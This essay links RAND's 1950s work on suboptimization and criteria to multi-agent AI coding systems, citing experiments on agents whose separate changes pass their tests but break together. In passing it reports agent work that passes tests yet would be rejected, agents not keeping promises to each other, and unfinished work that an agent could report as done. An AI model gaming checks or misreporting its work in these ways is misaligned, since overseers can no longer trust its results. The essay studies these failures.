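# Choosing subgoal criteria that stay faithful to higher objectives in AI systems

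## The problem and where it was first studied

A subgoal criterion is a test for judging one part of a larger task. Dividing up work requires such tests, because whoever does a part has to know what counts as success before the whole exists. But a part can pass its test while the whole fails or gets worse. Economists and military analysts in the United States studied this problem in the 1950s. It now arises again with AI agents, which are language models that work towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser.

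Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give a small example from programming. Two agents improve a service that looks up prices in a database, and neither sees the other's changes. The first agent makes the service faster by keeping a copy of each price someone looks up. It also changes the existing update function so that a new price deletes the old copy. The second agent adds a function that changes many prices at once and writes them straight to the database. Each change works alone, and the two merge without a reported conflict. But when someone uses the new function to lower a price from 100 to 80, the service still shows 100 because the old copy is still there. The first agent's change requires every price update to clear the copy, and the second agent had no way of knowing that.

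The price service is an illustration, but Xia and colleagues also produced this kind of failure in experiments. They took 12 real functions from Django, a popular framework for building websites, and scripted changes to how other code must use them, such as a new name or an extra required input. Meanwhile, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote code that relied on the old version. In 105 of 108 runs, at least one test passed with each change alone and failed with the two together. A short, accurate message about the other change prevented the failure in 89 of 108 runs. When agents redid 417 pairs of changes from Django's own history, only one of 834 runs failed this way. Human review had probably removed most of the conflicts from that history, and the 12-function tasks were designed to produce conflicts, so neither figure measures how often the problem arises in everyday work.

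### Goals, subgoals and criteria

The higher objective is what the whole system, organisation or user is trying to achieve, which in the example is a service that shows the right price quickly. A subgoal is an intermediate result, such as faster look-ups, that someone pursues because it should help to reach the higher objective. A criterion is a rule or test for choosing between options or deciding whether to accept a piece of work. Two programmers can share the subgoal of faster look-ups but use different criteria. One might accept any change that cuts the average time, while the other also requires proof that no price is ever out of date. Applying the second criterion to the merged program would have caught the error.

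A criterion can also miss the objective when one agent does the whole job. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, examines a benchmark of real software problems on which automated tests decide success. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing changes, which were written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The agents could not revise their work in response to comments, as a human programmer would, and METR does not treat the result as a fixed limit on their ability. The result still shows that passing the tests can be very different from producing a change the project can use.

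On a large task, nobody can judge every choice by the final aim. The final result arrives after most of the choices have been made, and a bad result seldom shows which part caused it. There are also too many combinations to compare. Charles Hitch, an economist who worked on military planning, gave the example of a new bomber in *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis* (1955). Its value depends on its speed, range and altitude, and on other variables such as its bases, its targets, its bombs and the enemy's defences. Hitch calculated that ten such variables with two possible values each give more than 1,000 cases, and with four values each they give more than a million. Faster computers help only in part, because someone must still find the data for every case. So planners reduce the problem to smaller ones, each of which needs its own criterion.

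### From bomber formations to the shape of an air force

Hitch wrote this at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research institute in Santa Monica, California, that did much of its work for the US Air Force. RAND's methods grew out of operations research, the use of mathematics and scientific method to help commanders decide how to use the forces they have. In *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning*, Quade and Boucher (1968) date operations research as a distinct occupation to the early years of the Second World War. The military had no experience with new weapons, radar above all, so scientists used calculation instead. They worked on tactical questions, such as how to search for submarines or place destroyers around a convoy.

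Hitch's example of a wartime problem is choosing a formation for bombers flying to targets deep in Germany. The type and number of aircraft, the targets, the bombs and the enemy's defences were all given. Only the formation and perhaps the flight path were open, which left at most sixteen cases by the same kind of count. The obvious criterion was to lose as few aircraft as possible for a given amount of destruction. Maximising destruction for a given number of lost aircraft would give the same answer for an attack of the same size. Such a simple measure seems to have been safe largely because everything else was fixed. A formation that saved aircraft could hardly interfere with the choice of bases or the design of the next bomber, since neither was being decided.

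After the war, RAND's analysts studied which aircraft and missiles the Air Force should develop for use five or ten years later, when the bases, the targets and the enemy's defences could all be different. According to Quade and Boucher, the name "systems analysis" came from these studies of weapon systems. Around 1950 the analysts began to apply the approach to national strategy as well. Experienced military analysts in the Pentagon were unenthusiastic about the idea because they regarded strategy as an art.

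Quade and Boucher explain the change with a household example. A man who wants to buy a washing machine knows roughly what he is after, so he can compare the capacity and five-year cost of several machines and pick the best buy. If he has only decided to spend more on his family's standard of living, the options include a car, a piano and a trip to Europe. Finding out what the family wants is then harder than finding out the prices.

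The Air Force was in the second position. Hitch remarked that saying its objective is to deter war or to win one does little good. The best force for a thermonuclear war is not the best force for small peripheral wars, and a concentration on missiles that would be right for 1966 might leave the country weak in 1960. The gains and losses also had no common unit, since nobody can add targets destroyed to crews lost and dollars spent. Analysts therefore "factored out" a smaller problem, in Hitch's term. They kept the variables that mattered most to it, set the others aside and looked for the best answer by a lower-level criterion. Hitch called this "sub-optimizing", which means choosing among a narrow set of options at a level below the highest.

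Only some problems allowed this. If the Air Force had already decided to keep part of its bomber fleet in the United States, an analyst could ask fairly safely whether larger aircraft or refuelling in the air was the cheaper way to give those bombers the range they needed. The choice between home and overseas bases was harder to isolate, because overseas bases had political and strategic effects far outside the bomber force. Telling such cases apart took judgement, and Hitch suspected that most failed analyses failed at this step, by leaving out something critical or by burying the question in useless data. He warned that analysts could very easily end up with "the optimal system for the wrong war at the wrong time" if they chose a poor criterion.

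One of Hitch's cases comes close to the modern problem. Some American interceptor aircraft carried weapons that gave each of them a 50 per cent chance of destroying a bomber it had met. This was excellent by Second World War standards, and most experienced officers were content with it. RAND's analysts looked at the whole defence instead. The country now had to stop one massive atomic attack, or at most a few, and getting an interceptor into position to fire cost so much that even the heaviest armament added little to the total. More weapons per aircraft would raise the killing power of the defence by nearly half, while the added weight would lower the aircraft's performance by about 5 per cent. Saving money on armament looked sensible only to someone who considered the armament alone. Hitch acknowledged that the analysis took no advanced method. He was sure that some officers had reached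 the same answer without written calculations, but the Air Force did not change its doctrine until the study appeared.

Economists joined this work when an early RAND study of the next bomber lacked cost data and RAND brought them in to help. They were used to thinking about business firms, which can compare their options, more or less, by profit. An air force has no such common measure, so an economist studying one soon has to ask what should take its place. Hitch headed RAND's economics department. Roland McKean, a colleague there, also applied cost-benefit analysis to water projects, where public spending raises much the same question. *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (Hitch and McKean, 1960) treats military planning as a problem of allocating resources, from the total a nation has available down to how efficiently the defence departments use their share. In 1961 Hitch left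 RAND to become Assistant Secretary of Defense and took with him a budgeting system that tied spending to the objectives it was supposed to serve.

After eight years of work on choosing criteria, Hitch claimed at most moderate success. RAND had found some criteria to avoid but few generally useful rules for choosing good ones.

### Subgoals enter artificial intelligence

RAND was also an early home of artificial intelligence. Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw of RAND and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS), whose first version dates from 1957. Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, describes it as a central part of RAND's work on artificial intelligence. The Air Force's Project RAND contract paid for it. Hitch knew Simon and tried to persuade him to spend more time at RAND. Hitch's work and the work on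 GPS developed there during the same period, and both dealt with goals too large to tackle whole, though this does not prove that either borrowed from the other.

In a 1959 paper in Computers and Automation, Newell, Shaw and Simon set out the program's main idea, the principle of subgoal reduction, which is to make progress by replacing a goal with a set of easier goals. They illustrated it with a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference between the parent's present state and the desired one is distance. A car changes distance, but the car will not start because it needs a battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the parent must first tell the shop that one is needed, so the next step is to telephone. Each subgoal comes from a difference between the present state and the desired one, or from an obstacle to the action that would remove that difference.

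GPS did this mechanically. Given a starting object *a* and a desired object *b*, it went through these steps:

1. Compare *a* with *b* and find the most important difference between them.
2. Look in a table for an operation that affects this kind of difference.
3. If the operation does not fit *a* as it stands, set up a new subgoal of changing *a* until it does.
4. Apply the operation, which gives a new object *c*, and then set the goal of turning *c* into *b*.

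In one problem from Newell's guide, the program has to turn the logical formula "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The two halves are in the wrong order, so the program applies a rule that swaps the sides of an "and". The formula still has "implies" where the target has "or", so the program uses another rule to rewrite "not-P implies Q" as "P or Q". It then swaps P and Q to get "Q or P".

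GPS also had a local criterion. Its programmers ranked the differences by difficulty, and the program counted removing a hard difference as progress even if easier ones appeared in its place. This rule of thumb could mislead. Newell, Shaw and Simon called the whole principle heuristic, meaning that it often works but guarantees nothing, and they noted that no chess or checkers program of the time made essential use of it. In GPS, the fourth step limited the harm that a misleading step could do. Anything a subgoal had left undone or spoiled still showed up when the program compared *c* with *b*, and the program could not finish until the two matched completely. This worked because the programmers had written down *b* in full as a formula. Hitch's Air Force had no such formula, and neither does a person who asks an AI agent for a good website.

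### Agents, scaffolds and subagents

Today's AI agents consist of a language model and the software around it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer, Anthropic, calls this software a harness or scaffold. The scaffold passes the task to the model, carries out the model's requests to use tools and returns the results. Many scaffolds also keep notes, run checks and decide when to stop. Testing an agent therefore means testing the model and the scaffold together. The guide also distinguishes an agent's report from the outcome. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome that matters is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

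For larger jobs, developers often use several agents. An orchestrator divides the task and assigns the parts to subagents, which often have little information beyond the brief they receive. An engineer at Anthropic built a related arrangement to write whole applications. One agent expanded a one-sentence request for a video game maker into a plan with 16 features and ten stages of work. A second agent wrote the program, and a third tested it as a user would. Before each stage, the second and third agents agreed on the criteria for completing it, and one stage had 27. A single agent given the same request produced something that looked right at first, but in its test mode the characters appeared and did not respond to the controls. The three-agent version was playable, but it cost more than 20 times as much.

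Both versions ran on Claude Opus 4.5. When the engineer switched to its successor, Opus 4.6, the model could keep the work coherent without the separate stages, and the engineer removed them. How finely a job has to be divided therefore depends partly on which model is doing it.

Dividing work between agents can cause problems of its own, as several experiments from 2026 found. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) gave two agents different parts of the same small program, in 51 tasks. With full written descriptions, the merged programs passed 58 per cent of their tests, compared with 89 per cent when one agent wrote everything. With only the names and inputs of the functions, the figures fell to 25 and 56 per cent. Typically, one agent stored records as a list while the other expected a dictionary, in which a program looks up each record by a key. The experiment made such clashes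 likely, because Chacón Sartori told one agent to prefer lists and the other dictionaries, and hid from both the code that would have shown which to use. Another agent, given the two conflicting halves and the full description, brought the pass rate back to 89 per cent. A report of the conflicts without that description did not help.

In *CooperBench* (2026), agents could talk to each other but still did badly. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25 per cent of tasks, around half the rate of one agent doing both parts, and they sometimes didn't do what they had promised each other. These models are no longer the strongest, so the exact rates are probably out of date, but the kind of error may last longer. In *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026), teams of agents built software from scratch. Most of the programs ran, and 86 per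 cent of the requirements the teams failed still earned partial credit. A typical fault was a function that deleted a user's account but left the user's messages in place, which an agent could easily report as finished.

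## Suboptimization and the choice of criteria at RAND

Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, argued that the value of an analysis depends above all on the choice of criterion. He thought that the analysts of the early 1950s refined their calculations but hardly considered what they were calculating, usually taking the first plausible criterion that came to mind. If several came to mind, they tried them all and compromised between the results, or left the compromise to a commander. An analyst who uses the wrong criterion answers the wrong question, so Hitch warned that the new methods might prove "worse than useless" to their users in government and industry.

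McKean (1953) took the argument further in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, a lecture given that April, and illustrated it with a joke about a motorcycle policeman who ran a speed trap outside Chicago. One regular victim had his car tuned to do 120 miles an hour. The next time the policeman chased him and began to close in, the driver accelerated out of sight. Passers-by found the policeman unconscious beside his smashed motorcycle. He had almost caught the car when it pulled away so fast that he thought his motorcycle had stopped, and he got off to see what was wrong.

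The policeman had judged his motion by the change in the gap between the two vehicles. This was a fair guide while the car kept a steady speed, but it failed when the driver did something new.

McKean's serious example is a firm that makes industrial machinery and wants to compare ways of delivering parts to its customers. Ideally it would choose the most profitable system, but it probably cannot trace how each system affects sales, revenue and profit. It therefore uses a measurable stand-in, which McKean called a proximate criterion. This might be the number of deliveries for a given sum, or the cost of a given set of deliveries. McKean argued that the firm has to choose this criterion carefully, because the cheapest deliveries may not be the most profitable.

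### Incomplete optimization and suboptimization

To optimize fully, a firm would have to compare every possible use of its resources under every possible set of outside events, and judge the results by exactly what it wants to maximize. Nobody can do this, so McKean called all real analysis incomplete optimization.

Some gaps are easy to see, such as when a firm compares railways with its own trucks but forgets air freight. But options that compete for the same money need not look alike, and McKean pointed out that bookkeepers and overhead cranes are alternatives too. Events such as sudden sales growth on the West Coast or a factory move can also make a sound answer wrong. Even profit is ambiguous. One policy may earn more this year and less later, while another earns more in every year but carries a risk of huge losses. The choice between them depends on how the managers feel about risk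 and delay.

Even a person in sole charge of the firm would face all these difficulties. McKean treated suboptimization as a special kind of incomplete optimization. It comes from dividing decisions between levels, so that someone below the top chooses from a narrower list of options. One person can also suboptimize alone, by setting a yearly budget for clothes and later choosing a suit without comparing it with every other use of the money.

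Lower levels of an organisation often have their own tests of success as well. The sales department tries to get the most sales per dollar of selling expense, and a foreman tries to turn out as few rejects as possible. Either may reduce the firm's profit, as when the foreman gets fewer rejects by slowing the production line too much. More data and faster computers can help with incomplete optimization by letting an analyst consider more options and possible events. But if the foreman's test ignores lost output, they only help the foreman calculate the wrong line speed more precisely.

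RAND's analysts did not use "suboptimization" as a term of blame. RAND's description of its edition of Hitch's *Suboptimization in Operations Problems* mentions the possibilities of suboptimizing as well as its limitations and dangers. L. D. Attaway, who wrote the chapter on criteria in Quade and Boucher, considered it necessary and permissible to make many decisions independently. Today people often use the word to mean that a part does well at the expense of the whole. Attaway's chapter calls the chosen option "suboptimum" because one could usually do better by varying everything at once, which suggests how the meaning could shift. In RAND's sense, though, a department can suboptimize and still pick the option that is best for the whole firm.

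### Three checks and a test

McKean gave anyone who suboptimizes three things to watch:

1. What the resources would be worth in other departments.
2. How the choice affects the costs and gains of other operations.
3. Whether the criterion, including its way of measuring costs and gains, agrees with the aim of the whole.

Suppose the machinery firm already has some idle trucks. What it paid for them no longer matters. If the firm's only alternative is to sell them, their cost to the delivery department is their resale value. If another department could make good use of them, their cost is their value to that department, which may be much higher. Private firms can often get this value from market prices. Government has fewer such prices to go by, and McKean thought this could be a serious problem in costing military operations.

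The second check covers effects that never appear in the delivery department's accounts. Owning trucks might let the firm place new factories more freely and so lower its production costs. But moving some goods by truck might leave too few others to fill a railway wagon, which would make those more expensive to send. The trucks could also carry advertising on their sides, which would benefit the sales department. McKean would subtract such side benefits from the cost of the trucks, and thought that charging prices inside an organisation could sometimes make departments take these effects into account.

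A target such as "deliver within 48 hours at the lowest cost" shows why the third check is needed. It leaves out whether deliveries are reliable and parts arrive undamaged, which customers also care about. McKean's other example was the storage of petroleum products. A company could look for the cheapest method that keeps the gum content below a certain level, but it would have to decide whether to measure the gum after two months or six, and whether to limit sediment, colour and ash too. An expert could name a dozen or more such variables, and an analyst can tell which of them belong in the target only from their effect on the company's business.

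McKean summed up the checks in a test: a lower level should use the criterion that top executives would use if they examined that particular problem. The problem stays narrow, so nobody has to plan the whole firm to choose a delivery system, but the test changes which consequences count. In the price service described earlier, a chief engineer looking at the first agent's faster look-ups would care about more than the average time and would ask what else could change a price in the database. The agent would have reached the same question by applying the test, but it could not have learned from the test about a function that someone else was writing at the same moment. McKean's first two checks also depend on facts that the lower level may not have.

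### Guns on merchant ships

*Methods of Operations Research* (Morse and Kimball, 1951), a textbook based largely on its authors' work for the US Navy, describes a case from the Second World War that shows how much can depend on the third check. Aircraft were seriously damaging many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean, so the authorities fitted some of the ships with anti-aircraft guns. The guns were expensive and were also needed elsewhere. Their crews received little training and shot down the attacker in only about 4 per cent of attacks. People argued for nearly a year over whether the guns were worth installing.

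The analysts who examined the records realised that this percentage was the wrong measure, because the guns were there to protect the ship. They compared ships that had fired on their attackers with ships that had no gun or had not used it. Both low-level bombers and dive-bombers were considerably less accurate when fired on, and the ships escaped more often. Morse and Kimball judged that the guns more than paid for themselves if they cut the chance of sinking by more than half, and the analysis settled the dispute in favour of the guns.

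The evidence was weaker than a controlled trial would have been. A crew caught by surprise may neither fire nor take evasive action, so surprise could account for part of the difference. The guns were worth more than they cost to install, but that doesn't show that merchant ships were the best place for them. McKean's first check addresses that question, and it would require a comparison with the other places that needed guns. These doubts concern how much the guns were worth and don't justify going back to counting aircraft shot down.

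Protection can itself be too narrow a measure, as the anti-torpedo nets on some merchant ships show. The nets stopped about 85 per cent of the Germans' electric torpedoes and 20 per cent of the air-driven kind. German submarines carried about 60 electric torpedoes for every 40 air-driven ones, so a net would stop 59 per cent of the torpedoes that struck it. It covered only three quarters of the ship, which reduced the protection to 44 per cent. This still seemed a strong case for nets, and about 600 ships received them. But only 25 of those ships were known to have been torpedoed, and only ten of the 25 were certainly using their nets at the time. Morse and Kimball estimated that the nets saved the equivalent of between three and four ships with their cargoes. Fitting the nets cost about twice the value of what they saved, without counting maintenance or the extra fuel and time used because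 the nets slowed the ships.

For a choice between quite different operations, analysts needed a measure that applied to all of them. In the second half of 1942, British aircraft could escort convoys, patrol the Bay of Biscay for submarines or bomb the submarines' bases. Morse and Kimball expressed the results of each in merchant ships saved:

| Use of the aircraft | Ships saved per 100 flights |
|---|---|
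| Escorting only convoys under threat | about 30 |
| Escorting all convoys all the time | about 3 |
| Patrolling the Bay of Biscay | 4 to 5 |
| Bombing submarine bases | about 1 |

The last figure shows how they did it. About 1,100 flights against the bases sank no submarines, but the damage delayed repairs and kept submarines from the sea for a total of about 15 months. A submarine on patrol sank about 0.8 ships a month, so the raids saved about 12 ships, a benefit that a count of submarines sunk would have left out.

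Even so, the table doesn't determine where each aircraft should go. Morse and Kimball advised that a very small force should protect threatened convoys, while a larger one should probably send some aircraft to the Bay. They noted that bombers borrowed from other missions could attack the bases but not do the other two jobs.

### The submarine screen

In May 1956 the mathematician Bernard Koopman addressed American operations researchers on the fallacies of their field. Hitch (1956), in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, agreed that the most common ones lay in the choice of criteria. Koopman named two bad ways to choose them. "Authorititis" means letting the customer choose the criterion. "Mechanitis" means using machines as a substitute for hard thinking. The analyst lists every measure that comes to mind and has the computer find the best option for each. Some analysts then followed a sort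 of majority vote among the results, which Hitch called the fallacy of "misplaced democracy". Others handed all the results to the customer, committing both of Koopman's fallacies.

Hitch suspected that analysts avoided the subject of criteria because it involves value judgements, which seemed unscientific to them. The journals were full of mathematical techniques, and most reports of actual studies mentioned the criterion only in passing. This neglect of criteria evidently continued. In *How the Choice of Measures of Effectiveness Constrains Operational Analysis* (1979), Gordon Raisbeck drew mostly on his own mistakes and concluded that he and many others had more often put too little effort into choosing measures than too much.

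McKean's test appeals to what top executives would choose after examining the problem. This differs from authorititis, because a client whom an analyst asks in passing has not examined the problem. McKean expected clients to describe their general objectives and researchers to turn these into a criterion. Morse and Kimball gave the executive a larger part. They thought that the person in charge must help decide, for example, whether to judge a traffic system by its accidents or by the number of vehicles it carries. Where nobody could settle on one objective, McKean too would have the analyst work out the cheapest way to reach each of several and leave the choice to the client. His test also assumes that the people at the top know what they want, which Hitch came to doubt by 1960.

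One of Koopman's examples was the screen, a formation of warships that protects merchant ships from submarines. He proposed to judge its defensive value by the probability of preventing submarines from getting through. Hitch replied that the surest way to prevent this is to keep all the ships in harbour. If a rule excludes that, the next surest way is an extremely dense screen. But the available warships could form only a few such screens, so perhaps too few merchant ships would cross the Atlantic. Another rule might prevent that too, but Hitch thought his point was already clear.

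Hitch warned that the criterion for a low-level problem must be consistent with high-level criteria. In this case, the high-level aim was to increase the flow of war shipping, the basic reason for having screens. He also warned against criteria that have to be "repeatedly hedged by constraints" to keep them from giving absurd results. A researcher can recognise the general features of the larger problem without solving it, so Hitch was not asking every analyst of screens to plan the whole Atlantic war.

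Screens were also used to attack submarines. Hitch objected to finding the best formation for attack and the best for defence, then combining the two. A formation halfway between them may do neither job well. He preferred to look for a common measure of both uses or, failing that, to invent a new formation that came close to the best at each.

### A wider measure for a wider choice

Hitch allowed that the probability of keeping submarines out might be a good criterion for some highly constrained problems. Attaway's chapter explains why, using the example of a choice between two ways of guiding interceptor aircraft. Under close control, a ground-based system tells each aircraft where to fly. Under broadcast control, the system sends out a general picture of the air and each aircraft works out its own course. Both are meant to prevent damage to the United States, but Attaway advised using the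 narrowest measure that would do, because a broader one takes far more work.

The probability of shooting down a bomber in one attempt is too narrow a criterion, even when everything except the method of control is fixed, because an interceptor can make several attempts in one flight. Suppose one method gives a 50 per cent chance on the first attempt but leaves no fuel for another, while a second method gives 30 per cent on each of three attempts. The first method does better per attempt, but the second shoots down more bombers per flight, an average of 0.9 compared with 0.5. If the force and its bases are fixed, the number of bombers shot down per flight should be an adequate measure.

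If the analyst must also choose the mix of aircraft types, the number of bombers destroyed per flight can be misleading. A force that shoots down 0.9 bombers per flight but can make only 100 flights in a campaign destroys 90, while one that shoots down 0.6 per flight over 200 flights destroys 120. The analyst therefore has to count the bombers destroyed in the whole campaign. If the number and locations of interceptors are also undecided, even this total isn't enough, because one arrangement may destroy more bombers than another and still allow more damage. Attaway would then count the Americans who survive.

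Walsh (1957), in *Inadequacy of Cost Per "Kill" as Measure of Effectiveness*, reached a similar conclusion about another common measure, the cost of each enemy aircraft or missile destroyed. This measure is often suitable for comparing the parts of a defence if the parts do not affect each other. If they do, it can mislead unless the analyst calculates it from the defence as a whole.

A criterion can stop being faithful to the higher objective even if nobody changes it. If the wartime analysts of bomber formations had also been free to choose the targets, counting lost aircraft would have favoured undefended targets, whether or not they were worth bombing. Someone who takes over an old criterion therefore needs to know what its makers held fixed.

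### When a constraint is a patch

Hitch's second warning is harder to apply than it sounds, because most usable criteria contain a constraint. Attaway illustrates this with two research programmes for a new aircraft engine. One brings a modest improvement, and the other a larger one at three times the cost. An analyst can't say which is better until someone sets either the required performance or the budget. Setting both is a mistake, because the required engine may be one that nobody can build or one worse than the money could buy. An analyst can do without such a limit only when gains and costs are in the same unit, so that one can be subtracted from the other.

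The number of constraints is also not a reliable sign of trouble. A buyer of petroleum may set a dozen limits on gum, ash and other properties, each for a good reason. In the price service, the rule that no price may ever be out of date is a legitimate constraint on the search for speed, because the service exists to show the right price and a programmer could have written the rule down before anyone proposed a faster design.

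Some invented numbers help show how the screen is different. A navy has 60 escorts, and each of its convoys contains 40 merchant ships. If it sends two convoys with 30 escorts each, submarines get through to 5 per cent of convoys. If it sends six with ten escorts each, submarines get through to 20 per cent. They sink five ships each time they get through. On average, the two convoys bring 79.5 ships across, and the six bring 234. By Koopman's criterion, sending two convoys is better than sending six, and sending none is better than either.

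If a rule requires at least three convoys to sail, the criterion selects exactly three, and if the minimum is raised to four, it selects four. The rule alone determines how many convoys sail. This is harmless if someone has worked out that the country needs the cargo of six convoys and has set the minimum accordingly, because the rule then reflects a higher-level decision. If someone picked the number only because the previous answer looked silly, the rule is a patch. The two rules can have exactly the same wording, so telling them apart requires knowing how the number was chosen.

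A better criterion needs no such rule. If the navy counts the ships that arrive, staying in harbour scores zero and two very dense screens score badly. But the six-convoy plan loses six ships on average, against half a ship for the other plan, and counting arrivals for only one crossing leaves out the later voyages that the lost ships would have made. Counting arrivals over a year or more would include most of that loss.

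Sometimes the better measure comes too late to help. An officer who has to place ten escorts around a convoy that sails tomorrow can't wait for a year's data on arrivals, so the chance of keeping submarines out may be a good enough criterion. The sailing date, the merchant ships and the number of escorts are already settled, so the officer can't keep the ships in harbour or overcrowd the screen. A planner with more freedom can check the criterion by ruling out the absurd answer and seeing which remaining option scores best. If that option is absurd for the same reason, as the dense screen was after the harbour, adding another constraint is unlikely to fix the criterion.

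## When doing well on a part also serves the whole

The chance of keeping submarines out was a good enough criterion for the officer with ten escorts, but a poor one for the planner who could also choose the number of convoys. A precise definition of a faithful criterion therefore has to include the options open to the part and what the rest of the system does.

Let *X* be the set of options open to one part of the system, and let *y* be everything the rest of the system does. *W*(*x*, *y*) is the value of the whole when the part chooses *x*, and *c*(*x*) is the score the criterion gives to *x*. The criterion is faithful for a given *X* and *y* if every option in *X* with the highest score also maximizes *W*(*x*, *y*) over *X*. If only one of the top-scoring options had to do so, a criterion that gave all options the same score would qualify. A faithful criterion may still rank the lower-scoring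 options in the wrong order.

In the easiest case, each part's score depends only on its own choice, no part's choice limits the others' options, and the value of the whole rises with each score. If every part maximizes its own score, the value of the whole is also maximized, because no other combination of choices would give any part a higher score. This holds even if the value of the whole isn't the sum of the scores. For example, if a process has three stages that must all succeed, and they do so independently with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole process succeeds with a probability of 0.648. Raising the middle stage's probability to 0.9 raises the overall probability to 0.729, so whoever runs that stage can improve the whole process just by making their own stage more reliable.

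Doing well on a part may not serve the whole when the part's score leaves out something that matters, as the foreman's count of rejects left out lost production. The same is true when one part's choice changes what another achieves, as in the price service, or when several parts need the same scarce resource.

### A shared checker

Suppose an agent that looks for bugs in a large program can either work carefully and send 40 reports, of which 20 describe real bugs, or search more widely and send 100, of which 25 do. A checker has to confirm each bug before anyone repairs it, and the higher objective is to confirm as many real bugs as possible.

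An agent judged by the number of real bugs in its reports will search widely, because the wide search finds 25 real bugs and the careful search finds 20. But if the checker can examine only 40 reports, drawn at random, it will confirm all 20 bugs from the careful search and only about 10 from the wide search, where 25 of the 100 reports are real. With 100 checks, it will confirm all 25 from the wide search. The two searches are equal at 80 checks, so the criterion is faithful to the higher objective when the checker can examine more reports than that and unfaithful when it can examine fewer, even if the agent and the objective stay the same.

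Judging the agent by the share of its reports that are real creates the opposite problem, because it always favours the careful search, which is better only when the checker can examine fewer than 80 reports. That threshold also assumes that the checker picks reports at random. If the agent could sort its 100 reports so that at least 21 of the real bugs were among the first 40, the wide search would win even with 40 checks. To choose well, the agent needs to know how many reports the checker can examine and how it selects them, unless someone conveys the scarcity in another way, such as by charging for each checking slot.

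Many criteria accept or reject work instead of ranking it. Such a criterion is faithful if it accepts only work that someone pursuing the higher objective would accept after seeing all the details. *The Aggregation of Controls and the Autonomy of Subordinates* (Montias, 1972) examines what happens when a supervisor sees only totals. In one example, a manufacturer orders a plant to make at least 50,000 pairs of shoes in the same mix of sizes as the previous quarter's sales. The plant makes 50,000 pairs in a different mix. The manufacturer accepts the delivery because checking the sizes costs too much and the shops, short of good shoes, don't complain.

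A supervisor who sees only a plant's totals has to accept any output whose totals match those of an acceptable one. If the plant's bonus also depends on those totals, the supervisor's check does not restrain the plant.

### Weak interactions

Separate criteria can still work well if the parts affect each other only a little. Herbert Simon, who helped create the General Problem Solver, called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions inside its subsystems are much stronger than those between them. He illustrated the idea in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) with a building whose rooms have thick walls and are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in one room soon reach the same temperature, while the rooms take much longer to affect each other. Someone predicting one room's temperature over the next hour can ignore the other rooms. Over several days the other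 rooms matter, but only through their average temperatures.

The loss from ignoring weak interactions between parts has a limit that is easy to calculate. Suppose the value of the whole is the sum of the parts' scores plus an interaction term between −ε and ε. If every part maximises its own score, the whole falls short of its best by at most 2ε, because no other combination has a higher sum of scores and the interaction term can differ by at most 2ε between two combinations. If ε is 3 and the scores add up to about 100, the loss is small, at most 6. But weak interactions can add up. Twenty parts form 190 pairs, and if each pair can add or subtract 0.1, ε is 19.

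Simon also used a parable about two watchmakers to explain why stable subsystems are useful, and *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) retells it for teams of AI agents. Each watch has 1,000 parts. One watchmaker assembles them in a single sequence, and the unfinished watch falls apart at any interruption. The other builds units of ten parts that hold together when put down, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. If the chance of an interruption is 1 per cent each time a part is added, the second watchmaker completes a unit in about nine of every ten attempts, while the first completes a watch in about four of every 100,000. Simon estimated that the second would work about 4,000 times as fast.

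Each unit in the parable is tested by whether it holds together on its own. The parable assumes that the finished units will fit together, but the two changes to the price service each passed this test and did not fit together. Sanders (1963), in *The Application of a Theory of Multi-Level Systems to Optimization Problems*, wanted to divide a problem where the coupling between its parts is weakest. But he did not try to work out where that is, and he noted that there was not yet a generally accepted definition of interaction.

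### When every part is at its best and the whole is not

In the 1950s the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner began developing a theory of teams, in which several people share one objective but know different things and control different decisions. Since they all want the same result, any failure must come from how the decisions and information are divided. *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems* (Varaiya, 1972) describes a central idea of this theory, the "person-by-person satisfactory" set of decision rules, in which no member can raise the team's expected result by changing only their own rule.

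This can still leave the team far from its best result. In the clash between lists and dictionaries in Chacón Sartori's experiment, suppose a program is worth 10 if both agents use dictionaries, 6 if both use lists, and nothing if they differ. When both use lists, either agent would reduce the value from 6 to 0 by switching alone. Each is therefore making the best choice given what the other is doing, even if its criterion is the value of the whole program. They can reach 10 only by switching together. Faithful criteria for every part therefore do not guarantee the best result for the whole, because each criterion is faithful only relative to what the other parts do.

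In 1962 Radner proved that this cannot happen in teams whose members act once, each on their own information, and whose costs are convex and smooth. The simplest case is like a hill with a single rounded top, where one member controls the east-west position and the other controls the north-south position. If neither can climb by moving alone, they must be at the top. The two file formats are like two separate peaks, so the theorem does not apply to them.

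Even on a hill with a single peak, improving one part at a time can get stuck on a sharp ridge. Suppose a production line has two stages and is only as fast as the slower one. If both handle three items an hour, speeding up just one does not raise output, but speeding up both does. Radner's theorem also has a technical condition that fails in some applications, and *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) describes later versions that relax it. These versions would not help much with a choice between lists and dictionaries, because there is nothing halfway between the two.

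The theory is even harder when members act in turn and one member's actions affect what another sees, as often happens among AI agents. In 1972 Varaiya found almost no general results for such teams. He also judged that working out the best joint rules for a team takes considerably more computation than solving the same problem for one decision-maker, so he concluded that a designer would divide the decisions only where physical or institutional constraints required it. Some of the literature assumed instead that dividing decisions saves computation. Varaiya thought researchers would have to study how team members exchange messages and revise their decisions before they could take that assumption seriously.

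### The second best

Sometimes one part of the system is in a bad state that nobody can change. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster analyzed this case in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). Suppose an economy is at its best only when several conditions all hold. They proved that if something prevents one condition from holding, meeting the others is in general no longer best, even if that is still possible.

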